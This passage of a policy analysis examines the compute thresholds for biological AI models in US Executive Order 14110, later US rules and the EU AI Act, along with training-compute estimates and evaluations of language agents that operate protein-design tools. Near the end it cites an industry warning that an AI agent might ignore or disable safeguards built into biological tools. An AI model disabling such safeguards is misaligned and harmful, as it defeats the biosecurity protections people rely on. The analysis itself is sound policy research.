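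These duties fit biological models poorly. A protein model that cannot write software or use tools is unlikely to raise concerns about software vulnerabilities or self-replication, so only the first of the four test subjects is clearly relevant to it. The questions about securing weights also make sense only if a company keeps them private. Epoch AI found that the vast majority of the biological sequence models in its dataset had freely downloadable weights. The government could learn who had made those weights but could not expect anyone to protect them.

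The order also required only "companies" to report on models, although it required companies, individuals and other organisations to report large computing clusters. Universities train many biological models. Commerce later proposed a definition of "company" that included academic institutions and research centres, but the order itself had no such definition.

### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

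Section 4.2(a) requires reports on "dual-use foundation models", a term that the order defines separately. Such a model:

- is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from unlabelled data)
- has at least tens of billions of parameters
- is applicable across a wide range of contexts
- performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health

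The order's examples of such tasks include helping non-experts to design or make biological weapons.

Most biological models would not meet this definition. The largest version of ESM2 had 15 billion parameters, which is arguably too few, and its data and uses were confined to biology. xTrimoPGLM-100B had enough parameters but was similarly narrow.

The biological entry would therefore cover very little if a model had to meet both the definition and the threshold. The wording of section 4.2(b) suggests that the threshold alone was enough, because the Secretary must require compliance for "any model" above it. Epoch AI treats the biological entry as a separate reporting category. Fist also thought the entry was meant for narrow models, not the general-purpose models described in the definition.

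Commerce was less clear about whether a model had to meet both the definition of a dual-use foundation model and the technical conditions. It wrote in its 2024 proposal that the reporting requirements were intended for dual-use foundation models that met the technical conditions, which implies that a model had to meet both. But it also planned to survey developers of biological models, and few of them would have received the survey if their models also had to meet the definition.

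The Seveso Directive avoids this problem by listing nickel powders by name, so it covers them even though none of its hazard categories covers cancer. The order's drafters probably wanted their biological entry to work the same way, but they attached it to duties written for a different kind of model.

### Where 10^23 came from

No official or insider explanation of the biological threshold is publicly known, but there is a reported one for the general threshold. According to Scharre, administration officials said they had set it at 10^26 operations to capture future systems but not existing ones. Leaked information suggested that OpenAI's GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the general threshold.

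The biological threshold may have followed the same logic, since 10^23 operations is a round number just above the compute used for leading biological models of the time. Epoch AI estimates that these models, including the largest ESM2, used 10^22 operations or more, and over a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

The exception is xTrimoPGLM-100B, which was trained with about 6 × 10^23 operations. Its training ended on 30 June 2023, four months before Biden signed the order. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the order's threshold as designed to capture future developments, but notes that this model already appeared to exceed it. The drafters may not have known about the model, or may not have minded covering it. Its developers were in China, so a reporting duty for US companies would probably not have applied to them. Based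 on public estimates, the lower threshold covered no existing American model when it took effect.

The factor of 1,000 between the thresholds looks less arbitrary when compared with the compute used to train existing models. GPT-4 used between 200 and 2,000 times as much compute as a biological model trained with 10^22 to 10^23 operations. Relative to the leading American models of each kind, the two thresholds were about equally strict. By Heim and Koessler's estimate for biological tools in general, the biological threshold was ten times stricter. The relative strictness of the thresholds therefore depends on whether one compares typical models or the largest ones, and on whether one includes xTrimoPGLM-100B, since GPT-4 used only about 33 times as much compute as that model.

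Concern about biological weapons probably explains why biology got an entry, as the order has a whole section on the subject. It does not explain why the drafters set the line at 10^23 rather than 10^22 or 10^24. They may have believed that models above 10^23 were dangerous, but nobody has published evidence that a biological model becomes dangerous at that point.

Executive Order 14110 also gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to report on which types of AI model might present chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and to recommend how to oversee them. It gave the Department of Defense 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on how AI, including generative models trained on biological data, could increase biological risks. The Academies also had to consider the security implications of datasets that the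 government hosts or funds. According to CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, these include some of the largest repositories of DNA sequences and protein structures.

The order set a threshold before calling for evidence, whereas the EU's working group on carcinogens did its research before recommending a quantity. Setting the threshold first is defensible for a temporary reporting rule, because reporting is much less burdensome than a ban and can itself provide evidence. But it means that 10^23 is best read as a guess about the size of the next generation of models. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train biological models had grown by a factor of eight to ten a year. At that rate, the leading models would pass the threshold within about a year.

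### The 2024 survey and proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent its first mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.

In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed turning this single survey into regular reporting (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, a developer would have to notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The developer would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about training, security and red-team results. After a notification, a developer with nothing further to report would have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

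The proposed regulation did not include the biological threshold. The bureau mentioned it only in a request for comments in its notice, saying that models trained primarily on biological sequence data "will be addressed in a separate survey". A company could therefore have trained a protein model with 10^24 operations without having to report it under the proposed rule.

The bureau did not explain the omission. It may have left out the lower threshold because it would affect more developers, including smaller ones. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters, and described them all as well-resourced technology companies. It used this to certify that the rule would have no significant impact on small businesses and organisations, so it did not have to carry out a longer analysis. Some small companies and university laboratories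 could plausibly afford a run of 10^23 operations, and including them would have made the certification harder to defend.

Another possible reason is that the proposal's justification had little to do with biology. The bureau argued that the government needed the information because American defence manufacturers would depend on large AI models, and gave military vehicles, signals intelligence and cybersecurity as examples. It also wanted to know whether models could help non-state actors obtain biological weapons, but that question applies to chatbots as well as protein models.

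The bureau proposed raising the order's minimum network speed for computing clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. But it left the biological threshold at 10^23 and did not ask whether this was the right figure.

### What the AI Safety Institute asked

A month later, another part of the Commerce Department asked the public about biological models. NIST's US AI Safety Institute, which studied how to test advanced AI, published a request for information titled *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) on 4 October 2024. Comments were due by 3 December.

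The order defined biological models by their training data, but the institute used a much broader description based on what models do. It described "chem-bio AI models" as those that can help to analyse, predict or generate new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. Its examples included tools for designing proteins, small molecules and viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells), as well as automated laboratories. The drug-finding system in Fist's example would fit this description, although it is outside the order's biological entry.

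Several of its questions concerned testing. It asked whether one evaluation method could work for many kinds of chem-bio model or whether each kind needed its own, and how to evaluate a model that has legitimate uses but might also produce harmful designs. The answers would affect any rule based on capability, because a regulator cannot set a capability threshold without an accepted test.

Other questions covered ways to prevent misuse, such as controlling training data, securing weights and filtering outputs. The institute asked which datasets could make a model most dangerous if used for further training. It also asked what might happen when a language model operates a specialised biological tool, or when several models run an automated laboratory without human intervention. An entry based on assessing each model separately could miss a danger that arises only when two models are used together.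 The institute also asked whether these models would strengthen or weaken the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

None of the questions concerned training compute, though a respondent could have raised the threshold because the institute invited comments on anything relevant. NIST said only that responses might inform its approach to biosecurity evaluations and safeguards. It did not connect the request to the biological survey that the Bureau of Industry and Security had promised three weeks earlier.

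### Revocation

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. Some accounts, including *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179. In that order, signed three days later, Trump told agencies to review what they had done under Executive Order 14110. The biological threshold had been in place for less than 15 months. The Biden administration had not finalised the proposed reporting rule, and there is no public sign that it sent out the separate survey on biological models.

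It is unknown whether anyone filed a report under the biological threshold. No such report is public, and the Defense Production Act generally requires the government to keep responses confidential. A developer of biological models could have received the January 2024 survey or reported voluntarily. But eight months after that survey, Commerce still described collecting information on biological models as something it would do in the future.

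At least one American model should have been reportable. The company EvolutionaryScale announced the protein model ESM3 in June 2024, while the order was still in force. Biohub's *ESM3* gives the model's training compute as more than 10^24 operations, over ten times the biological threshold.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the order showed that compute-based reporting was administratively workable, although nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if developers wanted to deceive the government. The January 2024 survey partly supports this for general-purpose models. The biological entry provides much weaker evidence, because the government never publicly identified a developer covered by the entry, settled what "primarily" meant or showed that it had collected a report.

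### US law since the revocation

The order's provisions on synthetic DNA outlasted its biological threshold. The order told agencies that fund life-sciences research to require researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. According to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Trump's Executive Order 14292 renewed this funding condition, and his administration's AI Action Plan has a similar provision with an enforcement mechanism. Screening can stop a dangerous sequence whether a person, a chatbot or a protein model designed it, if the supplier recognises the danger. The government does not learn from screening which models exist or what they can do.

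The main state laws on advanced AI have kept the general threshold but not the biological one. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. California's law also requires a foundation model to have broad training data and general uses, so a protein model would probably fall outside it even above 10^26. The law addresses biological weapons as a risk from general-purpose models, and it requires the largest developers to publish how they assess whether their models could give someone expert-level help in making such a weapon.

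The phrase "primarily biological sequence data" reappeared in a US Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 and restricts American investment in certain Chinese technology companies. Commerce's proposed figure of 10^26 matched the highest threshold Treasury had been considering, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*. The final rule prohibits investments connected with AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are primarily biological sequences. Treasury's biological threshold is ten times lower than its general one, compared with 1,000 times in the executive order. The rule applies to investors, so it does not require American developers to report the models they train, whatever their size.

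In Congress, the Senate bill S.3741 would regulate the companies that supply synthetic DNA, not the developers of biological models.

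## Which biological models the threshold catches and misses

There is no public record of anyone reporting a model because it met the biological threshold, so seeing which models it covered means estimating how much compute each took to train. Some developers publish the total, while others publish only parameter counts and the amount of training data, which are enough for a rough estimate using the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

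The six operations per parameter come from two stages of work on each token. The computer first runs the token through the model, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

### Estimates for individual models

The rule gives 6 × 10^23 operations for xTrimoPGLM-100B, six times the threshold. According to Epoch AI, the developers wrote in July 2023 that they were still training the model, so the true total may be higher.

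The rule gives too low a figure for ESM3 if only unique tokens are counted. The developers' preprint, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), lists 98 billion parameters and 771 billion unique tokens for the largest version. Six times the product of these numbers is 4.5 × 10^23, but the preprint reports 1.07 × 10^24, more than twice as much. This is probably because the model went through much of its data more than once, and each pass uses compute. The reported total corresponds to about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 2.4 passes on average. Both figures are well above 10^23, but the same mistake could put a smaller model below the threshold when its actual compute is above it.

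Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California, comes in two sizes. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the larger version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single DNA letter. That comes to 2.2 × 10^24 operations. The smaller version has 7 billion parameters and trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.008 × 10^23, less than 1% above the threshold. That margin is too small for an outsider to tell whether the model would have been reportable. If 7 billion is rounded from 6.9 billion, the model is just below the threshold. The rule of thumb was also worked out for transformers, and Evo 2 has a different design, so the estimate could easily be off by more than 1%.

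The largest biological model announced in 2026 appears to be EDEN, a DNA model from Basecamp Research. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* gives it up to 28 billion parameters and 9.7 trillion tokens, which works out to about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. Basecamp Research reports 1.95 × 10^24, slightly below the estimate for the larger Evo 2. The company compares this to "GPT-4 class models", but GPT-4 reportedly took about ten times as much compute.

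The table also includes three models for comparison. One is Evo 2's predecessor, Evo 1, which had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion DNA letters, according to *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation*.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compared with 10^23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESM2-15B (2022) | 15 billion | – | 10^22 or more | Below |
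| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times higher |
| Evo 1 (2024) | 7 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.3 × 10^22 | 8 times lower |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | – | – | Uncertain | Probably below |
| ESM3 (2024) | 98 billion | 0.77 trillion unique | 1.07 × 10^24 (reported) | 11 times higher |
| Evo 2, smaller version (2025) | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 | About equal |
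| Evo 2, larger version (2025) | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times higher |
| EDEN (2026) | 28 billion | 9.7 trillion | 1.95 × 10^24 (reported) | 20 times higher |

The rule of thumb does not work for AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaFold 2, because the model compares parts of a molecule with one another and so does far more arithmetic per parameter than a language model. The best indication of where it falls relative to the threshold is a 2024 count by John Halstead of the research organisation GovAI. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, he found only three public models that appeared to exceed 10^23: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica, a language model for science. AlphaFold 3, released earlier that year, was not among them, and neither was ESM2-15B.

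### Epoch AI's two censuses

Epoch AI has tried twice to survey the whole field. For its first census, in early 2024, it collected nearly 100 biological sequence models from literature reviews, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads, a method that favours well-known models. It charted the compute of 46 systems. One, xTrimoPGLM-100B, exceeded the biological threshold, and over a dozen were within a factor of ten of it.

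Epoch AI found at the time that training compute was growing eight- to tenfold a year. The largest known runs have not kept up that pace. If compute had grown eightfold a year from xTrimoPGLM-100B's level in mid-2023, the largest run would have reached about 10^26 operations by January 2026, when Basecamp Research announced EDEN at about 2 × 10^24. xTrimoPGLM-100B was unusually large for its time, so starting from it makes later growth look slower. But even starting from 10^23, the same growth would have led to nearly ten times EDEN's total. Companies may have larger models that they have not made public.

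The second census, from 2026, is much broader. Epoch AI searched three databases of scientific papers and used language models to filter the roughly 34,000 results and extract the details. This produced a list of 1,196 models released since September 2024, including drug-design tools, AI research assistants and leading chatbots as well as sequence models. Researchers annotated 72 notable models by hand and relied on AI assistance for the other 1,124, so individual records may contain errors. The census also leaves out papers that Epoch AI would have had to buy individually, and it has little information on models that drug companies build for their own use.

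Epoch AI could find or estimate training compute for only a small share of these models. The values range from 10^17 to 10^24 operations, so the 10^23 threshold is near the top. Most of the models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and many are too small to reach the threshold in practice. A protein model with 100 million parameters would need about 170 trillion training tokens to reach it. In its first census, Epoch AI estimated that all known protein sequences came to roughly 1.4 trillion tokens, so the model would have to train on every known protein about 120 times.

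The census also suggests who would have had to report. Universities produce most of the 1,196 models, but companies are much more prominent among the 72 notable ones. Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10^24 operations costs in the high millions of dollars. That is about ten times what Heim and Koessler's 2024 price per operation implies, though their price assumed cheap chip rental and left out staff. If Epoch AI is right, a run at the biological threshold costs closer to $1 million than to $70,000, and few university laboratories could spend $1 million on one model.

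The order asked developers for the results of any tests they had done on biological weapons and other dangers, but those who had to report might have had few results to give. Only 2.3% of the models in the census have a documented test of this kind, and most of those are leading language models. Among the other biological models, only 1.4% have safeguards.

### Models trained on mixed data

The order's lower threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Meta's Galactica has 120 billion parameters and took more than 10^23 operations to train. Its training data included two large biological databases, UniProt and RefSeq, but was mostly text, so Epoch AI concludes that it was probably not reportable. Halstead correctly lists Galactica as exceeding the compute threshold, but a model also had to meet the data condition to be reportable under that threshold.

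Epoch AI also describes a hypothetical language model trained with 10^25 operations on about 10 trillion tokens. If its developer included every known protein sequence, proteins would make up about 14% of the data. The model would therefore be exempt from the lower threshold and would need ten times as much compute to reach the general one. Yet if each token takes the same amount of compute, the model would use about 1.4 × 10^24 operations to train on proteins, which is more than all of ESM3's training, and ESM3 was reportable.

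A model trained on that many proteins may not be as good with them as ESM3, because it also has to learn everything else. Epoch AI says only that such models might match or exceed smaller, purely biological ones. But the example shows that "primarily" measures the share of the training data that is biological, not the amount. The Seveso entry for carcinogens has a similar rule for mixtures, but its cut-off is much lower. A mixture counts at its full weight once it contains more than 5% of a listed carcinogen.

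One reason to require a high share of biological data is that language models learn from enormous text collections that may contain some biological sequences, so a low cut-off could put ordinary chatbots under a compute threshold a thousand times lower. But a high cut-off is open to abuse. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that developers can easily manipulate a definition that depends on the percentage of biological data.

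How easily a developer could avoid the lower threshold by adding text depends on how the government measures the share of biological data, which the order left open. If it counts the tokens processed in training, the developer of the larger Evo 2 would have to add more than 9.3 trillion tokens of text to make DNA a minority. That would more than double the cost of training and probably make the model worse at biological tasks. If the government counts the data collected, a developer could make DNA a minority by collecting a huge amount of text and training on very little of it.

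Developers are also starting to mix language and biological training data deliberately. Some take a finished language model and train it further on proteins, as with Llama-molinst-protein-7b, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned to answer questions about protein structure and function. Others combine the data from the start. *Trion-1* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a single model for language, protein sequences and protein structures. As more of these models appear, it becomes less useful to ask whether a model is primarily biological.

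### Structures and small molecules

The order refers to sequence data, so a model trained entirely on biological data can also fall outside its wording. ESM3 was trained on 2.78 billion protein sequences, 236 million structures and 539 million proteins with notes on their function, according to The Decoder. Sequences make up 78% of its training records, so it would probably count as primarily trained on sequences.

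Even this count is debatable because of how ESM3 handles structures. EvolutionaryScale, which built ESM3, says it found a way to write each three-dimensional structure as a string of letters so that the model could process it like a sequence. A regulator could argue that the string is biological sequence data. A developer could reply that it is still a structure, just as a photograph stored as numbers is still an image.

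The question matters for more than one model because structures are the field's most common training material. In the second census, Epoch AI identified the training data of 1,009 models. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, appears in 159 of them, more than any other source. UniProt, the main sequence database, appears in 93, and ChEMBL, a database of small drug-like molecules, is third with 69. Models for designing small molecules are one of the two largest categories in the census, and the order, on any ordinary reading, doesn't cover those trained on ChEMBL.

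In 2023, the wording probably exempted few models that exceeded the compute threshold. Epoch AI's first census included structure-prediction models such as AlphaFold 2 and found only one model above 10^23 operations. The exemption would matter more if someone trained a very large model mainly on structures. The Protein Data Bank grows by only about 6.5% a year, but researchers can generate hundreds of millions of predicted structures.

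### Small specialised tools

The order did not cover most biological models because they are small, but small models can do useful work. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* reports the design of working new genes with Evo 1 and Evo 1.5. Evo 1.5 continued Evo 1's training with 50% more data, bringing its total to about 1.9 × 10^22 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

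Specialised tools often beat much larger general ones at the tasks they were built for. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a review of recent developments by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that this was still true in early 2026. It also mentions that a specialised tool, RFdiffusion, was used to design proteins that bind their targets about as tightly as antibody drugs do.

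A small test on one human gene also shows that a model at the threshold can do worse than smaller tools. *Beyond the Black Box* compares how well several programs tell harmful mutations in the gene from harmless ones. Each score is the chance that a program ranks a harmful mutation above a harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The smaller Evo 2 scored 0.708, and AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind adapted from AlphaFold 2, scored 0.935. Two other specialised programs scored 0.847 and 0.828. The comparison covers only 39 mutations, and Evo 2 had no training specific to this gene or disease, so it is weak evidence about Evo 2 in general.

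Small models are also reused more widely. About one in five models in the second census started from an existing model, and the ESM-2 family was by far the most common starting point, with 58 descendants. Even the largest ESM-2 model was below the threshold, so an order based only on training compute would not have required a report on the model family that other developers relied on most.

A lower threshold of 10^22 would have brought Evo 1, ESM2-15B and over a dozen other models of the time under the order. To cover the typical specialised tool, the threshold would have to fall by further factors of ten, and most of the developers covered would then be university groups. For this reason, Peppin and colleagues consider compute thresholds impractical for biological tools.

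### Does more compute make a better biological model?

A compute threshold makes sense if models trained with more compute are generally more capable. In biology, the best evidence for this comes from comparisons within one family of models. EvolutionaryScale reports that larger versions of ESM3 were better at a difficult design task, in which the prompt fixes the positions of a few amino acids and the model must design a protein around them. The gap between larger and smaller versions widened after further training on feedback about design quality. The developers were testing their own product, but the test measures a concrete ability.

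ESM3's best-known result is less informative about scale. The developers made 96 of its fluorescent protein designs in the laboratory, chose a dim but unusual one, and had the model generate 96 more from it. One of these glowed about as brightly as natural proteins, although only 58% of its sequence matched its closest known relative. The result is impressive, but without the same experiment on a smaller model, it doesn't show how much compute contributed.

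Brixi and colleagues found that the larger version of Evo 2 outperformed the smaller one in some respects. It was more sensitive to damage in certain small regulatory RNAs and better at predicting how fast human cells break down messenger RNA. It was trained with 22 times the compute but also on nearly four times the data, so it is unclear which of the two caused the gains. xTrimoPGLM-100B also beat the smaller ESM2-15B on most benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

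In the 2026 census, Epoch AI judges that progress across the field depends more on the availability and quality of data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for capabilities related to misuse. In 2024 it wrote that protein language models had benefited greatly from more compute. The two statements are compatible because the later one covers many kinds of model that are very different from language models. The 2026 view is an expert judgement, and Epoch AI did not test it by holding data constant and varying compute.

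*A Comprehensive Review of Transformer-based language models for Protein Sequence Analysis* (2025) cites research that found diverse data to be as crucial as scale. The chief technology officer of Basecamp Research, which trained one of the largest biological models, says that "bigger models alone aren't enough". His company's main asset is a private collection of DNA data, so he has a commercial reason to think so.

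Evo 2 provides the clearest evidence that a model's abilities depend on its training data as well as its compute. It was trained with 22 times the threshold's compute, but its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data as a precaution against misuse. When they tested the model on mutations in proteins from viruses that infect humans, the viruses that most worry biosecurity experts, its predictions of the mutations' effects showed no correlation with laboratory results. On bacterial and human proteins, the model was competitive with leading protein models.

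The threshold would have caught Evo 2 even though its developers filtered its training data. Catching it would still have had some value, because the developers released the model's weights, and Epoch AI notes that further training can restore a capability that developers removed by filtering data. But a government that knew only the compute figure could not have distinguished Evo 2 from a model of the same size trained on every known virus.

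Model design further weakens the link between compute and ability. Brixi and colleagues report that their design reduced errors on DNA faster than a standard transformer as training grew. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* argues against the recent preference for designs of this kind. As long as researchers disagree about which design uses compute best, two models trained with the same amount may differ considerably in ability.

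Halstead wrote in 2024 that how well compute predicts the capability and risk of biological tools was an open question. He expected a weaker link than for language models because biological tools are so varied. Later evidence supports him. More compute tends to produce a better model within a family, at least on subjects its data cover, but compute is a poor guide for comparing models from different families. The biological threshold applied the same number to all of them.

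### General-purpose models that use biological tools

Biological tools are hard to use. Many have no chat window, and the user has to prepare files, type commands and interpret technical output. A general-purpose model can increasingly do this work. In June 2026, for example, Basecamp Research made some of its EDEN models available through Anthropic's Claude Science, so scientists could use a very large biological model from a general-purpose assistant.

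In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested 15 leading language models on nine tasks from a protein-design project of a kind that could serve good or bad ends. One task was to plan the project, and the other eight were to carry out parts of it, in some cases by running existing biological tools or interpreting their results. Each model attempted each task ten times. The researchers withheld details that might help someone cause harm.

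Seven of the models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, refused every task. Of the eight that took part, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best. Only Gemini 3 Pro got at least one perfect score on each of the eight practical tasks. The four models with freely downloadable weights did worse than these two on most tasks.

A model can succeed once on every task and still be unlikely to complete the whole project. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of completing it by multiplying the model's success rates on the eight tasks, which gives about 3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The real figure could be lower, because the researchers supplied the correct answers from earlier tasks where a model needed them, so its mistakes did not carry over. It could also be higher, because a person working with the model could notice a failure and try again.

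Eleven human experts did three of the tasks without AI help. They matched or beat the leading models at operating a design tool but scored lower at planning, averaging 0.55 out of 1 against 0.88 for both Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The results suggest that these models could already spare a newcomer much of the reading and preparation but are still unreliable at the parts that need biological judgement. All 15 models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The refusals show that the developers' safeguards worked on these prompts, but not what the seven models could have done without them.

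The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that develop the most advanced AI, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that such combinations could let less skilled people use existing biological tools and could help experts design things that would otherwise be impractical. The Forum calls its findings preliminary, and most of its claims are about what might happen. But its members sell the general-purpose models in question, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate the dangers.

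According to the brief, a language model combined with a biological tool may have capabilities that are "not readily apparent when either is evaluated in isolation". The forum therefore wants developers to test the two together. It also doubts that safeguards built into individual tools are enough, because an AI agent may ignore or disable them. It expects that agents could help non-experts build new, narrow tools, which would probably need far less than 10^23 operations.

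Executive Order 14110 applied its compute thresholds to each model separately. A language model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have been reportable, but a smaller one used with AlphaFold 3 would probably have triggered neither threshold. The US Chemical Safety Board found the same weakness in lists of reactive chemicals, where the danger often came from a combination of chemicals that no entry described.

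The Seveso Directive deals with some combinations of substances by taking each quantity as a fraction of its threshold and adding the fractions. This would not work for combinations of AI models, because the total would not depend on what the models can do. A language model trained with 10^25 operations is at a tenth of the general threshold, and a specialised tool trained with 10^20 is at a thousandth of the biological one. The total is 0.101, even if the tool only designs harmless enzymes for washing powder.

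## Biological models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has no separate threshold for biological models. The Act's safety duties for models apply to a biological model only if it counts as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. A general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it or if the European Commission designates it. These duties therefore don't cover a biological model that isn't general-purpose, however dangerous it is.

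### Two tiers of duties

A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Only these additional duties deal directly with dangers such as biological weapons development.

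Under the first tier, a provider that releases a model's weights under a genuinely free and open-source licence doesn't have to keep the documentation or supply it to others, unless the model poses systemic risk. Most biological sequence models have freely downloadable weights, so many of them might qualify.

### The test for a general-purpose model

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other systems, but it does not specify how wide the range must be. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a more practical test in paragraph 17. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images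 or video.

The European Commission chose this 10^23 figure as the compute that developers typically use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. At six operations per parameter per token, this is enough compute to train on about 17 trillion tokens. The figure is unrelated to the identical one in the US executive order. The draft figure was 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The Commission raised it because it considered the draft's examples below 10^23, which were research models from academic groups and non-profits, unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

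In the EU, a model of any kind meets the entry test in paragraph 17 only if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The EU and US rules therefore treat mixed training data in opposite ways. Galactica probably fell outside the US biological entry because its training data were mostly text, but it meets the EU test because it can write text and used enough training compute.

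Paragraph 20 allows exceptions in both directions. A speech transcription model generates text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well, even if it was trained with 10^24 operations. A model that does not meet paragraph 17 is still general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's examples of models outside the rules include ones for playing chess and for modelling weather or physical systems. None of its examples is a biological model.

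The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it intends to follow the interpretation they set out.

### Hopkins's two repairs

Melissa Hopkins, a policy adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (2025) that paragraph 17 leaves some of the most dangerous models unregulated. She thinks chatbots might help more people attempt a biological attack, while biological models could make any attack far more destructive. The EU's code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, recognises both dangers, but a company that reads the guidelines could reasonably conclude that the Act doesn't cover its protein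 model.

Hopkins's first proposed fix is for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, to confirm that proteins and DNA count as language. She points out that paragraph 17 does not require the language to be human. ESM3's largest version reads and writes strings of amino acids, and it took about 10^24 operations to train, well above the compute figure.

Counting any string with regular patterns as language fits poorly with the surrounding paragraphs of the guidelines. The European Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and wrote that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". It also assumes that a chess model may be unable to generate text, which would make little sense if such strings counted as language, since chess moves are easy to write as strings of symbols. *The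 Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the EU should regulate ESM3, but it too concludes that the guidelines mean human language.

Under Hopkins's second proposed fix, which relies on paragraph 20, the AI Office would publish criteria for deciding when a biological model is general enough. She argues that ESM3 stores a great deal of biological knowledge and reasons across the sequence, structure and function of proteins. She adds that biological models combine well, because one model's output, such as a viral genome, can be another's input.

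The second repair has firmer support in the Act. Under one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training should count as significantly general. Even the smallest ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, fits that description. But the next recital lists text, audio, images and video as typical outputs of such models, and the Act does not settle whether a wide range of tasks within one field is enough. Qureshi and colleagues list designing new proteins, predicting their structures and labelling their functions among ESM3's tasks. A regulator used to chatbots might treat these as a single task, even if a biologist would probably not.

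The point about combining models is weaker. Almost any program can supply input to another, so being able to do so does not by itself distinguish a general model from a narrow one. The point better supports testing combinations of models.

The two repairs would also cover different versions of ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the smallest version, because anyone can download it, and give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, but ESM3's developers report that figure for the largest version. Even if they had trained the smallest version on as many tokens, about 1.8 trillion, they would have used only about 1.5 × 10^22 operations. The downloadable version would fail the compute part of paragraph 17 however "language" is defined, and only paragraph 20 could cover it.

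### Rules for a class or decisions on single models

Hopkins wants the AI Office to publish guidance for biological models as a group. She argues that if the office judged each model's generality separately, it might treat similar models differently, and the rules would build up piecemeal, as in case law. Models that nobody brought to the office's attention would stay unregulated. This last objection is serious because a provider that believes its model is outside the Act has no reason to contact the office.

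Even with guidance for the whole group, the European Commission would still have to make decisions about individual models. The largest biological models whose training compute is known or estimated used about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Either of Hopkins's proposed fixes would therefore put ESM3 only in the first tier. EvolutionaryScale would have to document the model and summarise its training data, but would not have to assess biological risks unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk. The developer of an open model such as Evo 2 might mainly have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a data summary. The summary could still be useful if it showed whether the training data included dangerous viruses.

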